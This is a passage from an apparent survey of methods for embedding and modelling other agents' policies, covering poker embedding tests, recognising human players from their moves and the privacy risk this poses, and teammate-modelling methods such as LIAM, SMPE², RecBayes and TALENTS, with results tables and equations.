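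The Hopper result comes from only two training runs. When the researchers reversed the regions, the advantage nearly disappeared, with Behavioral INR reaching 74 per cent and the variational autoencoder 72 per cent. The encoders also used windows of 16 past steps, while the fitted vector can use a whole episode, so some of the original advantage may come from having more evidence.

The researchers treated each of 21 Formula 1 drivers as a policy and held out some racing contexts, such as the Monaco circuit. Behavioral INR identified the driver 19 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for the best alternative and 5 per cent for guessing. When the training and held-out contexts were swapped, every method was close to chance. It was also easier to identify the track than the driver from Behavioral INR's embeddings, as one would expect if much of a driver's behaviour depends on the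 next corner.

Behavioral INR did badly at chess. Even without any shift, its probe accuracy was 37 per cent, against 77 per cent for the variational autoencoder. In the fullest set of results, it came last of the four main methods in all seven splits. The paper gives two sets of figures for specialization, 50 against 70 per cent and 35 against 49, and Behavioral INR trailed in both.

Kang and Narasimhan suggest that encoders do well at chess because players repeat openings and the same positions recur. But they had built the chess splits partly to prevent a model from relying on memorised openings, and the encoder still won. They also mention that chess has many possible moves, often including several that are almost equally good, and this reason seems at least as important. A method that fits one smooth function to a single game may have too little evidence to find a player's preferences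 among those moves. The results support fitting for some continuous control problems, but they don't show that an encoder that wins elsewhere must have used a shortcut.

### Five tests on poker policies

Wang and colleagues ask what an embedding is useful for, using games small enough to calculate many of the answers exactly. Kuhn poker has three cards and one round of betting, and Leduc poker has six cards and two rounds. The policies are neural networks with random weights. The standard way of choosing those weights made the policies almost identical, so the researchers used a wider spread. They then set five tasks:

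- **A:** predict a policy's average payoff against an opponent that plays at random.
- **B:** predict the payoff when two given policies play each other.
- **C:** predict how much the best possible opponent would win from a policy.
- **D:** given a policy's embedding, play well against it immediately.
- **E:** identify which policy produced a new trajectory.

Since each policy is a network, an obvious way to represent it is to compress its weights. Wang and colleagues trained an autoencoder to do this, but its embeddings predicted payoffs no better than always guessing the average. For task B in Kuhn poker, their error was 10 per cent higher than that of the average guess. Similar weights needn't produce similar behaviour, and very different weights can produce the same behaviour. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections, for instance, reorders the weights without changing the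 policy. A second autoencoder, trained to reproduce the original network's actions instead of its weights, also did no better than guessing the average.

Encoders that received trajectories did much better. The table compares Wang and colleagues' contrastive encoder with their version of Grover and colleagues' hybrid, which combines imitation with a triplet loss. Identification is the accuracy of picking the right policy out of 500, where chance is 0.2 per cent. The payoff columns give the reduction in squared error compared with always guessing the average.

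| Game | Encoder | Identification (E) | Payoff against random play (A) | Payoff for a pair (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | Contrastive | 47.9% | 71.1% | 47.2% |
| Kuhn poker | Hybrid | 25.7% | 72.4% | 51.6% |
| Leduc poker | Contrastive | 57.8% | 27.8% | 8.6% |
| Leduc poker | Hybrid | 38.9% | 32.3% | 18.7% |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | Contrastive | 97.5% | 9.0% | 43.0% |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | Hybrid | 95.8% | 48.5% | 45.3% |

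The contrastive encoder was better at identification in every game, and the hybrid was better at predicting payoffs. The 4.5-point difference on task A in Leduc poker is within the variation between training runs, but the pattern is much clearer in phantom tic-tac-toe, where players can't see each other's marks. There the contrastive encoder identified almost every policy, but a linear predictor using its embeddings could predict very little about how well a policy would do against random play.

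Wang and colleagues suggest two reasons. Imitation trains the hybrid to reproduce action probabilities, which determine payoffs. The contrastive loss compares only the directions of vectors, so their lengths can't encode how strong a tendency is.

Recognising an opponent also did little to help beat it. In Liar's Dice, a bluffing game, the contrastive encoder identified 89.5 per cent of policies. Wang and colleagues then used its embeddings to choose a response to each of 50 new opponents from a library of 450 policies. They estimated how well each response would do from its known results against opponents with similar embeddings. This earned an average payoff of 0.351, compared with 0.343 for always choosing the response with the best average record and 0.538 for the best choice in hindsight. The embeddings therefore closed about 4 per cent of the gap between the last two. A learned measure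 of similarity did no better, so they concluded that the embeddings lack the necessary information. However, they tested only linear adjustments to the embeddings, and a more flexible method might still extract it.

The evidence on tasks C and D is more limited. The only embeddings that clearly helped came from a network that had learned a population of policies and their vectors together. That method used a different set of policies, so its scores aren't comparable with those of the other methods.

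### Why no single score ranks embeddings

An embedding can do perfectly on one measure and fail on another. If 500 policies each have an arbitrary code number, a classifier can identify every policy, but the numbers contain no information about payoffs. If each policy's embedding is its payoff against random play, that payoff can be read directly from the embedding, but two opposite styles that earn the same amount become indistinguishable. An embedding that records the last few actions may predict the next one well without identifying the policy or predicting its payoff.

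A complete description of a policy can score worse than a learned embedding. Wang and colleagues also represented each policy as a list of the probability of every action in every situation. In Leduc poker this list has 2,808 numbers, and a linear predictor using it reduced the error on task A by 22 per cent, a smaller reduction than with either encoder's 128-number embedding. The list probably has too many entries for a linear predictor to learn from a few hundred examples. A low probe score can therefore mean that the information is missing or that it is in a form the probe can't easily use.

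The right measure depends on what the embedding is for. Recognising a returning opponent requires identity information, choosing among counter-strategies requires payoff estimates, and planning around a teammate's next moves requires action predictions. To find out whether any of these scores depends on a shortcut, researchers also have to test the same policy in different situations.

### Recognising people by how they play

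Behavioural stylometry is the task of identifying a person from their decisions alone. In *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues trained an encoder on games by 16,181 amateur chess players. They gave it 100 games by an unknown player and compared the average embedding with those of 2,844 candidates, each represented by 100 other games. This method identified the right player 98 per cent of the time.

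Much of this accuracy could come from memorised openings. A simple baseline that used only a player's first five moves was right 93 per cent of the time. When the researchers removed everything before move 15, the baseline's accuracy fell to 24 per cent and the encoder's to 86 per cent. The encoder therefore captures much more than the opening moves, including for players it had never trained on.

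The embedding may still depend on the kinds of position that openings lead to. The researchers split individual players' games as White by whether they opened with the king's pawn or the queen's pawn, and the average embeddings of the two groups were as far apart as those of different people. This is close to a state-shift test, since the player stays the same while the positions change, and the embedding does poorly on it. The main experiment wouldn't reveal this weakness because it split each player's games at random, so both halves probably contained a similar mix of openings.

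The number and variety of people in the training set also matter. *PlayerEmbed* (Schneider, Sparrenberg and colleagues, 2026) identifies players of an online platform game from two minutes of mouse and keyboard input. An encoder trained on 100 players recognised those players 99.98 per cent of the time but new players only 64 per cent of the time. With 1,000 training players, accuracy fell to 95 per cent for familiar players and rose to 88 per cent for new ones, even though there were more candidates to choose from. An encoder can easily tell a small group of players apart using details that don't help to identify anyone else.

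Schneider and colleagues found that the encoder had picked up some real and stable differences in the input that came from players' software rather than their personal style. Four small groups of players stood apart from everyone else in the embedding space. When the researchers watched their games, they found that two groups used unusual software settings and the other two appeared to use cheating software.

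Strong players are harder to tell apart. McIlroy-Young and colleagues' encoder identified only 31 per cent of highly ranked players from move 15 onwards, compared with less than 4 per cent for the baseline. *Mixture of Masters* tested several methods on ten leading grandmasters, with 1,000 training games each, and none reliably told them apart. It attributes this to the best players knowing much of the same theory and often agreeing on the best move.

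Omi and colleagues' style vectors identify human chess players very reliably, but they raise the accuracy of predicting a player's next move only from 54.4 to 59.0 per cent. Both results are possible because identification can combine evidence from many moves. Identifying one of 47,864 equally likely players takes ln 47,864 ≈ 10.8 nats of information. If 100 games contain 3,000 of the player's moves, an average of 0.004 nats per move is enough, which would barely change any single prediction.

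The gap may be even wider in Go. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* reports up to 97 per cent accuracy in identifying 200 players from the first ten moves of 100 games. In *Matilda* (2026), adding a vector for each player changed move-prediction accuracy by at most about 0.1 percentage points. The professionals in that experiment had only three training games each, but the result was similar for amateurs with several times as many. The two studies used different players and methods, so they don't prove that the same embedding would identify players accurately but fail to improve move prediction.

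### Privacy

These methods can connect accounts that people want to keep separate. McIlroy-Young and colleagues give the example of a player who uses an anonymous account to try out new ideas. They point out that marginalised people often benefit most from anonymity, and that the same approach could work on more sensitive records, such as driving behaviour or the movements of mobile phones. Games companies also have legitimate uses for these methods. Schneider and colleagues mention detecting stolen or shared accounts and experienced players who pose as beginners.

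The published accuracies probably overstate the danger to a particular anonymous player. In the chess experiments, the right person was always among the candidates, but someone investigating a real account may have none of that player's other games. Accuracy also fell to 54 per cent when McIlroy-Young and colleagues expanded the pool to 41,184 players, many of whom had played fewer games. Even so, correct identification more than half the time in a pool that large is a serious loss of anonymity.

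For privacy, it makes little difference whether an embedding holds the policy or a shortcut. Someone linking two accounts can use a favourite opening or an unusual software setting just as well as a deeper pattern of decisions, if it appears in both. A shortcut is easier to remove, though. McIlroy-Young and colleagues suggest that players could make their accounts harder to link by using different openings on each, but acknowledge that this takes effort. Kang and Narasimhan put the responsibility on those who hold the data, and recommend consent, restricted access and privacy-preserving processing before anyone applies such methods to sensitive human behaviour.

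## Encoding a teammate from one's own partial view

Most of the encoders described so far take the modelled agent's own trajectory as input, and the ToMnet also received the whole maze. A working teammate has much less information. For example, the cook at the stove can judge what the stranger found in the cold store only from what the stranger carries out.

In a simulator, though, researchers can record what every agent sees, train a network on these records, and withhold them when the network has to act. The records are called privileged information, and the arrangement is called centralised training with decentralised execution. Papoudakis and colleagues used this arrangement for Local Information Agent Modelling (LIAM), the method in their comparison of policies with and without an encoder. Later methods differ mainly in how much privileged information they still need.

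### How LIAM works

1. At the start of each episode, the training program picks a policy for the other agents from a fixed set. The controlled agent never learns which one.
2. At every step, a recurrent encoder (an LSTM) reads the controlled agent's new observation and its previous action, and updates the embedding z_t.
3. The controlled agent's policy receives its current observation together with z_t and picks an action.
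4. During training, a decoder receives only z_t and tries to reconstruct what the other agent observes and does at that same step.
5. After training, the researchers discard the decoder. The encoder and the policy run on the controlled agent's own data.

The encoder and decoder minimise

L = (1/H) Σ_t [ |f_o(z_t) − o′_t|² − log f_π(a′_t | z_t) ]

where z_t = f_w(o_1, …, o_t, a_1, …, a_t−1). Here H is the length of the episode, o and a are the controlled agent's observations and actions, and o′ and a′ are the other agent's. The functions f_o and f_π are the decoder's two outputs. If there are several other agents, LIAM treats them as one combined agent, so the decoder's output grows in proportion to their number.

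The first term makes z_t carry information about what the partner can see, which may include things hidden from the controlled agent. The second term is the imitation loss again, except that the encoder has to predict the partner's action without seeing the partner's data.

The controlled agent learns its policy by advantage actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, while the encoder is also learning. Gradients from the reward stop at z_t and do not reach the encoder, so the encoder keeps whatever helps reconstruct the partner's side of the episode, whether or not it is useful for choosing actions.

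### Three environments and two reference points

Papoudakis and colleagues made ten fixed partner policies for each of three environments.

In double speaker-listener, two agents must each reach the landmark of their own colour, which is red, green or blue. Each agent sees its partner's colour but not its own, so the two must inform each other through messages. The researchers wrote the partners' message codes by hand and trained five pairs of agents to navigate by messages.

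In level-based foraging, two agents collect four pieces of food on a 20 × 20 grid. Each agent and each piece has a level, and agents can lift a piece only if their levels add up to at least the level of the piece. The controlled agent sees four squares in every direction. Its possible partners include four that follow hand-written rules, such as heading for the closest food, and six trained with reinforcement learning.

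In predator-prey, the controlled agent is the prey and sees only what is near it. It gains a point if one predator catches it and loses a point if two or more do. Each of the ten policies assigns each of the three predators a behaviour drawn at random from four hand-written and six trained ones.

LIAM's returns should fall between those of two baselines. The upper baseline, FIAM, has an encoder that receives the partner's real trajectory even after training. The lower baseline, NAM, is a recurrent policy with no separate model of the partner. Averaged over five training runs, LIAM's return was closer to FIAM's than to NAM's in all three environments.

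Some of this gain may come from the extra information available during training. In foraging and predator-prey, the other agents see the entire environment, so a decoder that reconstructs their observations also reconstructs the map. An embedding that records the location of food the controlled agent can't see would help that agent even if it contained nothing about the partner's policy.

### Why identity and contrast did worse

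CBAM, the observer mentioned earlier, is an alternative that learns only to identify the partner's policy. Unlike LIAM, it needs policy labels in training. It came close to LIAM only in double speaker-listener. In predator-prey, two policies can share the behaviour of one or more predators, which probably makes the labels hard to infer. A label also leaves out what the partner currently observes. When the researchers combined every message code with every navigation policy to make 100 partners, LIAM's lead over CBAM in double speaker-listener grew considerably.

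The contrastive alternative, CARL, has one encoder for the controlled agent's trajectory and another for the partner's, and learns to match trajectories from the same episode. Papoudakis and colleagues attribute its lower returns to how easy this matching is. If the controlled agent sees its partner on a certain square, the partner's observation contains the same position, and that shared detail can be enough to identify the match. Training then does little to make the encoder store anything else. LIAM's decoder, by contrast, has to reconstruct the partner's whole observation.

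### Working out a hidden colour

The embedding can hold information that the controlled agent can't see, such as its own colour in double speaker-listener. In one episode, the controlled agent is red and its partner is blue. The partner can see that the controlled agent is red, so the decoder has to reconstruct that colour as part of the partner's observation.

At step 0, the decoder's values for red, green and blue were all about 0.3. The squared error should produce this, because the prediction that minimises it is the average of the possible answers, and three equally likely colours average to a third each. If the evidence made red 80 per cent likely and the other two 10 per cent each, the ideal output would be 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The values therefore behave roughly like probabilities, though nothing in the network keeps them between 0 and 1.

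The controlled agent then sent various messages while its partner moved in response. By step 7 the decoder's output favoured blue, and the agent set off for the blue landmark. After about ten exchanges the output switched to red, and by step 20 the agent was heading for the correct landmark. In the set of ten partners, each way of navigating was paired with one message code, so the partner's reactions probably helped the agent interpret its messages. This agent took longer than usual. Across episodes, the reconstructed colour and the predicted partner action were each correct more than 90 per cent of the time after ten steps.

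The embedding therefore contained information about the world that the partner had and the controlled agent at first lacked. This goes beyond representing the partner's habits, but it does not show that the embedding represented a belief in the sense of the Sally-Anne test. Because the partner always saw the colour correctly, an encoder that represented the partner's belief about the colour would have scored the same as one that represented the true colour.

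A plot of the embeddings at step 20 fits this reading. Episodes with the same partner policy lay close together, but each policy formed several clusters. Papoudakis and colleagues suggest that the clusters reflect the controlled agent's colour and the message it was receiving.

### What LIAM needs, and what it leaves open

LIAM's ablations, run only in double speaker-listener, removed one part at a time. Returns fell significantly when the decoder reconstructed only the partner's actions or only its observations. They also fell when the encoder read only the controlled agent's actions or only its observations. The encoder needs both because the controlled agent's actions include its messages and its observations include the partner's reactions. The version that performed worst used no privileged information and learned to predict the controlled agent's own next observation and action.

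A variational version also performed worse than the plain one. It output a distribution over embeddings, with a penalty for departing from the previous step's distribution. The researchers believe the penalty was too restrictive and left the embeddings with less information. They tried weighting the penalty and replacing it with a different distance, but found no important benefit over the simpler design.

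The main returns all come from games with the same ten policies that the controlled agent met in training. They show that the agent can tell these partners apart during an episode and respond to each, but not whether it could do the same with a new partner.

Papoudakis and colleagues acknowledge two limits. When observations are images, a squared error gives every pixel the same weight, although most pixels have nothing to do with the partner. The more basic limit is that the partner's actions must affect what the controlled agent observes. Where they don't, the encoder can only learn an average over the possible partners.

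*SLICR* (Rafieioskouei, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) uses a small game to show how severe that second limit can be. A ship has to cross a grid to reach harbour while a pirate tries to intercept it, and each sees only its own position. The pirate can block any single route, but each of its strategies leaves some route open, so a ship that knew the strategy could always reach harbour. Until the two meet, however, nothing the ship observes depends on the pirate, so an encoder like LIAM's would have no evidence to work with. In larger games where observations do give evidence about opponents, Rafieioskouei and colleagues trained a new encoder and decoder with privileged data and improved on an opponent-modelling baseline by up to 90 per cent. Their system also turns a logical statement of the goal into rewards and filters out experience with irrational opponents, so the improvement can't be attributed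 to the encoder alone.

### Passing on the uncertainty

LIAM's policy receives one vector, with no separate measure of how reliable it is. An agent that knows it is unsure about its partner may want to use a few moves to learn more. *Deep Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Learning* (Zintgraf, Devlin and colleagues, 2021) introduced MeLIBA, which gives the policy a belief represented by the mean and variance of a normal distribution over embeddings. Like the ToMnet, MeLIBA splits the embedding into a character and a mental state. It learns both with a variational autoencoder trained to predict all of the partner's remaining actions.

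Their first test was the Game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each chooses to swerve or go straight. If only one swerves, that driver scores 0 and the other scores 8. If both swerve they score 1 each, and if neither does they lose 1 each. The pair play 13 rounds. Depending on its type, the partner swerves only after its opponent has swerved once, twice or three times in a row. The best plan is to keep swerving until the partner first swerves, which reveals its type, and from then on to go straight exactly when the partner is about to swerve. Against a partner that needs k swerves, each cycle of k + 1 rounds then earns 8 points. That averages 4, 2.7 or 2 points a round for k = 1, 2 or 3, compared with 1 point each for two drivers who always swerve.

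MeLIBA learned this plan with only two numbers in its embedding. The character separated the three types within a step or two, and the mental state tracked the number of swerves. A version without the mental state did worse, since a fixed description cannot capture how close the partner is to swerving. Papoudakis and Albrecht's earlier variational autoencoder, whose policy receives a random sample from the belief, did worse still. However, an ordinary recurrent policy also found the best plan.

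The methods ranked differently in a treasure hunt, where the controlled agent does best by collecting the coins that its partner ignores. The sampling method, MeLIBA, and the version of MeLIBA without a mental state all averaged about 10 points. The recurrent policy averaged 7.7, and a policy that couldn't adapt averaged 1.3. Predicting the partner's actions clearly helped, but representing the uncertainty made no measurable difference.

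MeLIBA needs the full state and the partner's actions during both training and use, so it doesn't solve the problem of the partial view. *A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2022) considers a learner that may not know how many teammates it has because some are out of sight. It describes three ways to represent the learner's belief: a fixed-length vector with information about each teammate, a set of concrete guesses called particles, or a distribution over vectors.

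### A transformer in place of the recurrent encoder

*TransAM* (Wallace, Siddique and Cao, 2025) keeps LIAM's training targets but replaces its LSTM encoder with a transformer, which can compare any two moments of the episode directly, whereas an LSTM has to carry everything forward in its memory. The transformer reads the controlled agent's rewards as well as its observations and actions. Training still requires the other agents' observations and actions, but the trained encoder uses only the controlled agent's own history.

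In four environments, including Overcooked, TransAM achieved returns at least as high as those of an "oracle" that received the other agents' current observations and actions. LIAM's returns were similar to TransAM's, so TransAM's clearest gain over LIAM was in predicting actions. Other methods can beat the oracle, so its returns are not an upper bound. It receives the information raw, in one large input, and may have trouble learning to use it.

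More accurate predictions did not reliably bring more reward. A method called PEL, which adds a contrastive loss to imitation, predicted the others' actions as well as TransAM or better in three of the four environments, yet had the lowest returns in most of them. The same gap appears within TransAM when Wallace and colleagues vary its design on a task where three agents spread out to cover three landmarks:

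| Version | Return | Accuracy of predicted actions |
|---|---|---|
| Full TransAM | −48.76 | 85.7% |
| Reward, action and observation merged into one input | −48.94 | 78.7% |
| Average over all past steps instead of the latest vector | −49.37 | 61.7% |
| Decoder predicts actions but not observations | −49.93 | 72.1% |

Averaging over past steps reduced accuracy by 24 percentage points but the return by only about 1 per cent. Leaving out the partners' observations reduced accuracy less and the return more, which agrees with LIAM's ablation. Reconstructing what the partners observe seems worthwhile in its own right.

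### Letting the reward shape the embedding

If accurate reconstruction does not guarantee high reward, one remedy is to train the embedding on reward directly. *Online Ad Hoc Teamwork under Partial Observability* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) does this with ODITS, a method for ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent joins teammates it has never trained with.

ODITS learns two vectors. During training, one encoder reads the full state and the teammates' actions and produces a vector c, the "teamwork situation". A second encoder reads only the controlled agent's latest observation, the one before it, its last action and its last reward, and produces a stand-in, z. The controlled agent uses z to score its possible actions, and a further network combines the score u with c to estimate the team's future reward, G(u, c). The main loss is the usual one for learning such estimates:

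L_Q = [ r + γ max G(u_next, c_next) − G(u, c) ]²

where r is the team's reward and γ discounts later rewards. The vector c therefore has to capture whatever about the teammates changes the team's prospects, and nobody asks it to reproduce their actions. A second loss pulls z towards agreement with c:

L_MI = KL( p(z | b) ‖ q(z | c, b) )

Here b is the local data, p is the distribution that the second encoder outputs, and q is the output of a helper network that also receives c. The design ensures that G never falls as u rises, so the action with the highest score is also the best one for the team. When acting, the agent needs only the local data.

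Unlike LIAM's main experiments, this one tested the agent with new partners. Gu and colleagues trained teams with five algorithms, picked 15 teammate policies that behaved differently, and kept seven for testing. With these seven, ODITS did better than three methods that sort teammates into known types, in a predator-prey game and a game about saving buildings from fire. Those methods were designed for agents that see everything, but the researchers gave them partial observations, which put them at a disadvantage. The seven new teammates also came from the same algorithms as the eight used for training. Removing L_MI lowered performance, and replacing z with a fixed random vector lowered it further.

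### When every agent is learning

All these methods train one agent with partners whose policies stay fixed. *Enhancing Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Modelling and Adversarial Exploration* (Kontogiannis, Papathanasiou et al., 2025) introduces SMPE², in which all teammates learn at once, each with its own model of the others. SMPE² needs every agent's observations during training, but once trained, each agent needs only its own.

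They object to LIAM's design on the ground that the reward has no influence on the embedding, so it fills up with details that don't help the agent act. SMPE² gives each agent a set of learned filters w, numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply the features of the others' observations:

L_rec = | w̃ · o′ − w · ô′ |²

Here ô′ is the reconstruction, and w̃ is a slowly updated copy of w that keeps training stable. A feature with a filter near 0 contributes almost nothing to the loss. Setting every filter to 0 would make the loss 0, so a second term favors large filters. A separate critic learns to estimate future reward from the filtered observations, which raises the filters on the features that matter for reward.

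The embeddings also guide exploration. An agent earns a bonus of 1/√n for reaching an embedding that it has produced n times, which sends it towards unfamiliar observations. These observations then become new training targets for its teammates' decoders.

Kontogiannis and colleagues built a multi-agent version of LIAM for comparison, and SMPE² clearly beat it. They attribute this partly to LIAM's prediction of teammates' actions, because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of teammates. Four teammates with five actions each have 625 combinations. They also note that LIAM lacks SMPE²'s filters and exploration bonus. The bonus may matter most in the foraging tasks, where rewards are rare, since SMPE² failed completely in some tests without it. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much better SMPE²'s embeddings are than LIAM's.

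### Doing without the teammates' data

Privileged information is easy to get in a simulator but hard to get anywhere else. For example, no recording shows exactly what a human colleague saw. Ma and colleagues give this as the reason for training their contrastive encoder, CLAM, only on the controlled agent's own observations. Once trained, CLAM still needs only those observations.

CLAM matches two windows cut from the same episode and masks some of the steps in one of them. The encoder therefore has to recognise the partner from incomplete data, which prepares it for the start of an episode, when it has seen few steps. A classifier trained on the resulting embeddings correctly identified the partner's policy 60 per cent of the time within ten steps, compared with under 40 per cent without the masking. CLAM also learns which moments to weight most heavily when it combines them into one vector.

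In four scenarios with ten partner policies each, CLAM outperformed reinforcement learning without a partner model by at least 28 per cent, and on two StarCraft maps it roughly tripled the win rate. It also beat LIAM, which had access to the partner's data during training. To test what information the embeddings contained, Ma and colleagues trained a small network to predict the predators' actions in a predator-prey game. With CLAM's embedding, the network's accuracy rose from about 20 per cent, which is chance, to about 50 per cent at step 10 and over 70 per cent after step 30. A predictor without the embedding stayed below 50 per cent, but it had only the current observation, so any summary of the past would produce part of the improvement.

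These results seem to contradict LIAM's ablation, in which the version without privileged data came last, but the training tasks differed. Predicting one's own next observation may require little knowledge of the partner, while matching windows rewards encoding anything that stays constant through an episode, including the partner's policy. The choice of encoder may matter too. Wallace and colleagues got moderate returns from a contrastive method whose recurrent encoder also read only the controlled agent's data. Nobody has yet varied the privileged data while holding the encoder and the loss constant across all these environments, so the value of that data remains uncertain.

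*RecBayes* (Ribeiro, Oren and colleagues, 2025) also presents a method that never receives the state or the teammates' actions. It builds on *Making Friends in the Dark* (2023), whose method needed neither but required a probabilistic model of each possible team and task. Experts had to write these models beforehand as tables, which limited the method to environments with fewer than 5,000 states.

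RecBayes replaces the tables with a recurrent classifier. For each known combination of team and task, the agent first learns a separate policy by reinforcement learning and keeps its own observations and actions from those games. The classifier then learns to name the combination from these records. In use, it turns the agent's history so far into a probability p(k) for each combination k, and the agent mixes its policies accordingly:

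π(a) = Σ_k p(k) π_k(a)

If the classifier gives one team a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3, and the policies for those teams go north with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2, the agent goes north with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. The method doesn't need the teammates' data, but someone has to label each training game with its team and task.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested it on foraging and predator-prey grids with up to 970,200 states, where the agent saw a 5 × 5 window. The table shows the average number of steps that a team needed to finish when one member was replaced and the replacement had to identify both team and task:

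| Environment | Original teammate | Learned policy, told the team and task | RecBayes | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, 7 × 7 | 7.7 | 7.6 | 12.0 | 168.1 |
| Predator-prey, 7 × 7 | 12.6 | 10.7 | 16.8 | 209.4 |
| Foraging, 10 × 10 | 10.3 | 26.7 | 37.4 | 339.0 |
| Predator-prey, 10 × 10 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 26.3 | 353.0 |

The researchers scale these results so that random actions score 0 and the original teammate scores 1, and call anything above 0.9 near optimal. Because random play is so slow, an agent can take many more steps than the original teammate and still score well. In the smaller foraging game, RecBayes took 56 per cent more steps and scored 0.97. In its worst case, when it had to identify only the task in the larger predator-prey game, it took 78.7 steps, compared with the original teammate's 12.1, and scored 0.85.

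The RecBayes classifier eventually identified the right team and task in every setting. Identifying the partner works better here than it did for CBAM, perhaps because there are only three team strategies and the agent has a trained response for each combination of team and task. But RecBayes, like type-based reasoning, handles only known teams.

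## Choosing actions with unfamiliar teammates

RecBayes had already learned a response to every team it could meet. An agent that joins strangers has no such learned response, even if its embedding of them is accurate. For example, a cook may correctly judge that a newcomer never washes plates, but the cook must also have learned to wash them in that case. An agent can learn such responses only by practising with many different partners.

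Systems for working with unfamiliar teammates usually combine a varied population of training partners, a policy that takes the partner's embedding as input, and a rule for updating the estimate of the partner during play. The most demanding version of the task is zero-shot coordination, in which the agent must cooperate with a new partner immediately, without further training.

### Populations of training partners

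The easiest partner to obtain is a copy of the agent, but two copies that learn together often settle on conventions that nobody else follows. For example, if both always pass onions across the same stretch of counter, one of them may keep waiting there for a human who carries the onions around the counter instead.

Several methods produce more varied partners. Fictitious co-play trains several agents with copies of themselves, each from a different random starting point. It also saves versions from partway through training, so the population includes less skilled partners. Maximum entropy population-based training (MEP) adds a reward for variety across the population. CoMeDi favours agents that score badly when paired with one another, which pushes them towards incompatible conventions. It also includes a safeguard against agents that learn to sabotage the game.

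Researchers can also give agents preferences by rewarding or penalising particular events. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) did this for TALENTS, the system in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*. They used a harder version of Overcooked, with two recipes, three cooking stations and a time limit on each order. One agent might gain 20 points each time it washes a plate, while another loses 30. The researchers defined nine preferences in three groups of three and trained one agent for every combination of likes and dislikes within a group, for a total of 24 agents (3 × 2³).

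### From partner types to actions

TALENTS turns such a population into a policy as follows:

1. Members of the population play together, and the researchers record between 500 and 700 games of 2,400 steps each.
2. A variational autoencoder learns from the recordings. Its encoder compresses 50 steps of an agent's behaviour into eight numbers, and its decoder uses these numbers and the current observation to predict the agent's next 50 actions.
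3. K-means clustering divides the vectors into groups, which serve as partner types. The researchers choose the number of groups with the silhouette score, which is high when vectors lie close to their own group and far from the others. In the kitchen called Open, this gave 11 types.
4. For each training game, the program picks a type and draws a vector from it, and the decoder plays the partner. It picks types that the agent has trouble with more often.
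5. The controlled agent, or cooperator, learns by reinforcement learning with these partners. In training, it receives the partner's true type.

The type affects the cooperator's choice in a simple way. The policy network gives each action a score based on the current observation, l(o), and then adds a learned list of numbers for the partner's type c:

π(a | o, c) = softmax(l(o) + b_c)

If washing and chopping have equal scores and are the only available actions, a bias of 1 towards washing raises its probability from 0.50 to 0.73. The bias for a given type is the same in every situation, so it can make the cooperator wash more often with a certain type of partner, but not only while that partner is at the grill. Adding the type to the network's observation would allow such distinctions, but Li, Shi and colleagues tried that and found that the cooperator responded less distinctly to different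 types and scored lower.

### Tracking a partner who switches

TALENTS does not run its encoder on a new partner. The researchers considered this unreliable, particularly with people, because a new partner's behaviour may differ from the training data. Instead, the decoder predicts the partner's next action once for each type, and the system then compares these predictions with what the partner did. The loss for type c is ℓ_c = −log p(a | z_c, o), where z_c is a vector from that type's group. A procedure called fixed share then updates the weights of the K types in two steps:

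w̃_c = w_c exp(−ηℓ_c) / Σ_j w_j exp(−ηℓ_j)

new w_c = (1 − α) w̃_c + α/K

This would be Bayes' rule, as in type-based reasoning, if η were 1 and α were 0. Li, Shi and colleagues set η to 0.2, so each action counts for less, and α to 0.4, which spreads 40 per cent of the total weight equally across the types at every step.

Suppose there are three types, and the partner washes a plate. The type that mostly chops gave this action a probability of 0.05, the type that mostly washes gave it 0.82, and the type that mostly serves gave it 0.37:

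| Type | Old weight | Loss | Weight after the loss | Weight after sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chops | 0.50 | 3.0 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Washes | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Serves | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.23 | 0.27 |

One washed plate puts the washing type narrowly ahead, so the cooperator, which always responds to the leading type, changes its behaviour. Sharing never changes which type leads at that step, but it keeps every weight at or above α/K, here 0.13, so any type can regain the lead within a few steps. It also makes old evidence fade. When the weights are close together, an action keeps roughly 60 per cent of its influence after one further step and 8 per cent after five. TALENTS can therefore detect a switch quickly, but it is poorly suited to recognising habits that appear only over many steps.

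Without sharing, the weights depend on each type's total loss since the start of the game. If one type builds a lead over 1,200 steps, then loses it at the same rate after the partner changes, the right type needs another 1,200 steps to catch up. Li, Shi and colleagues tested this by replacing the partner at step 1,200 of 2,400. The version without sharing failed to adjust and earned less in the second half. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025), an earlier account of the same system, attributes this to an "irrecoverably strong bias" towards the original partner's strategy.

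Fixed share also guarantees that its total prediction loss over T steps will not be much higher than that of the best sequence of types, chosen in hindsight with m − 1 switches. The difference grows no faster than √(T(m ln K + m ln(T/m))), so the average difference per step shrinks as the game goes on. Li, Shi and colleagues conclude that, even with an entirely new kind of partner, TALENTS will do no worse than the best response to the most similar known type. But the guarantee covers only prediction loss, and the type that best predicts a partner's actions may not be the one whose response earns the most reward with that partner. The guarantee also assumes a sharing rate suited to the number of switches.

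### Results with agents and people

The researchers compared TALENTS with a best-response agent, which practised directly with members of the population, and with GAMMA, which Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*. GAMMA also generates partners with a variational autoencoder but doesn't identify their types. The table shows average scores with 12 held-out preference agents, plus or minus the standard error, when all three methods had trained on the preference population:

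| Kitchen | TALENTS | GAMMA | Best-response agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 842 ± 36 | 574 ± 53 | 470 ± 52 |
| Hallway | 643 ± 81 | 513 ± 34 | 454 ± 87 |
| Ring | 648 ± 17 | 388 ± 17 | 640 ± 28 |
| Forced Coordination | 57 ± 9 | 48 ± 3 | 79 ± 9 |

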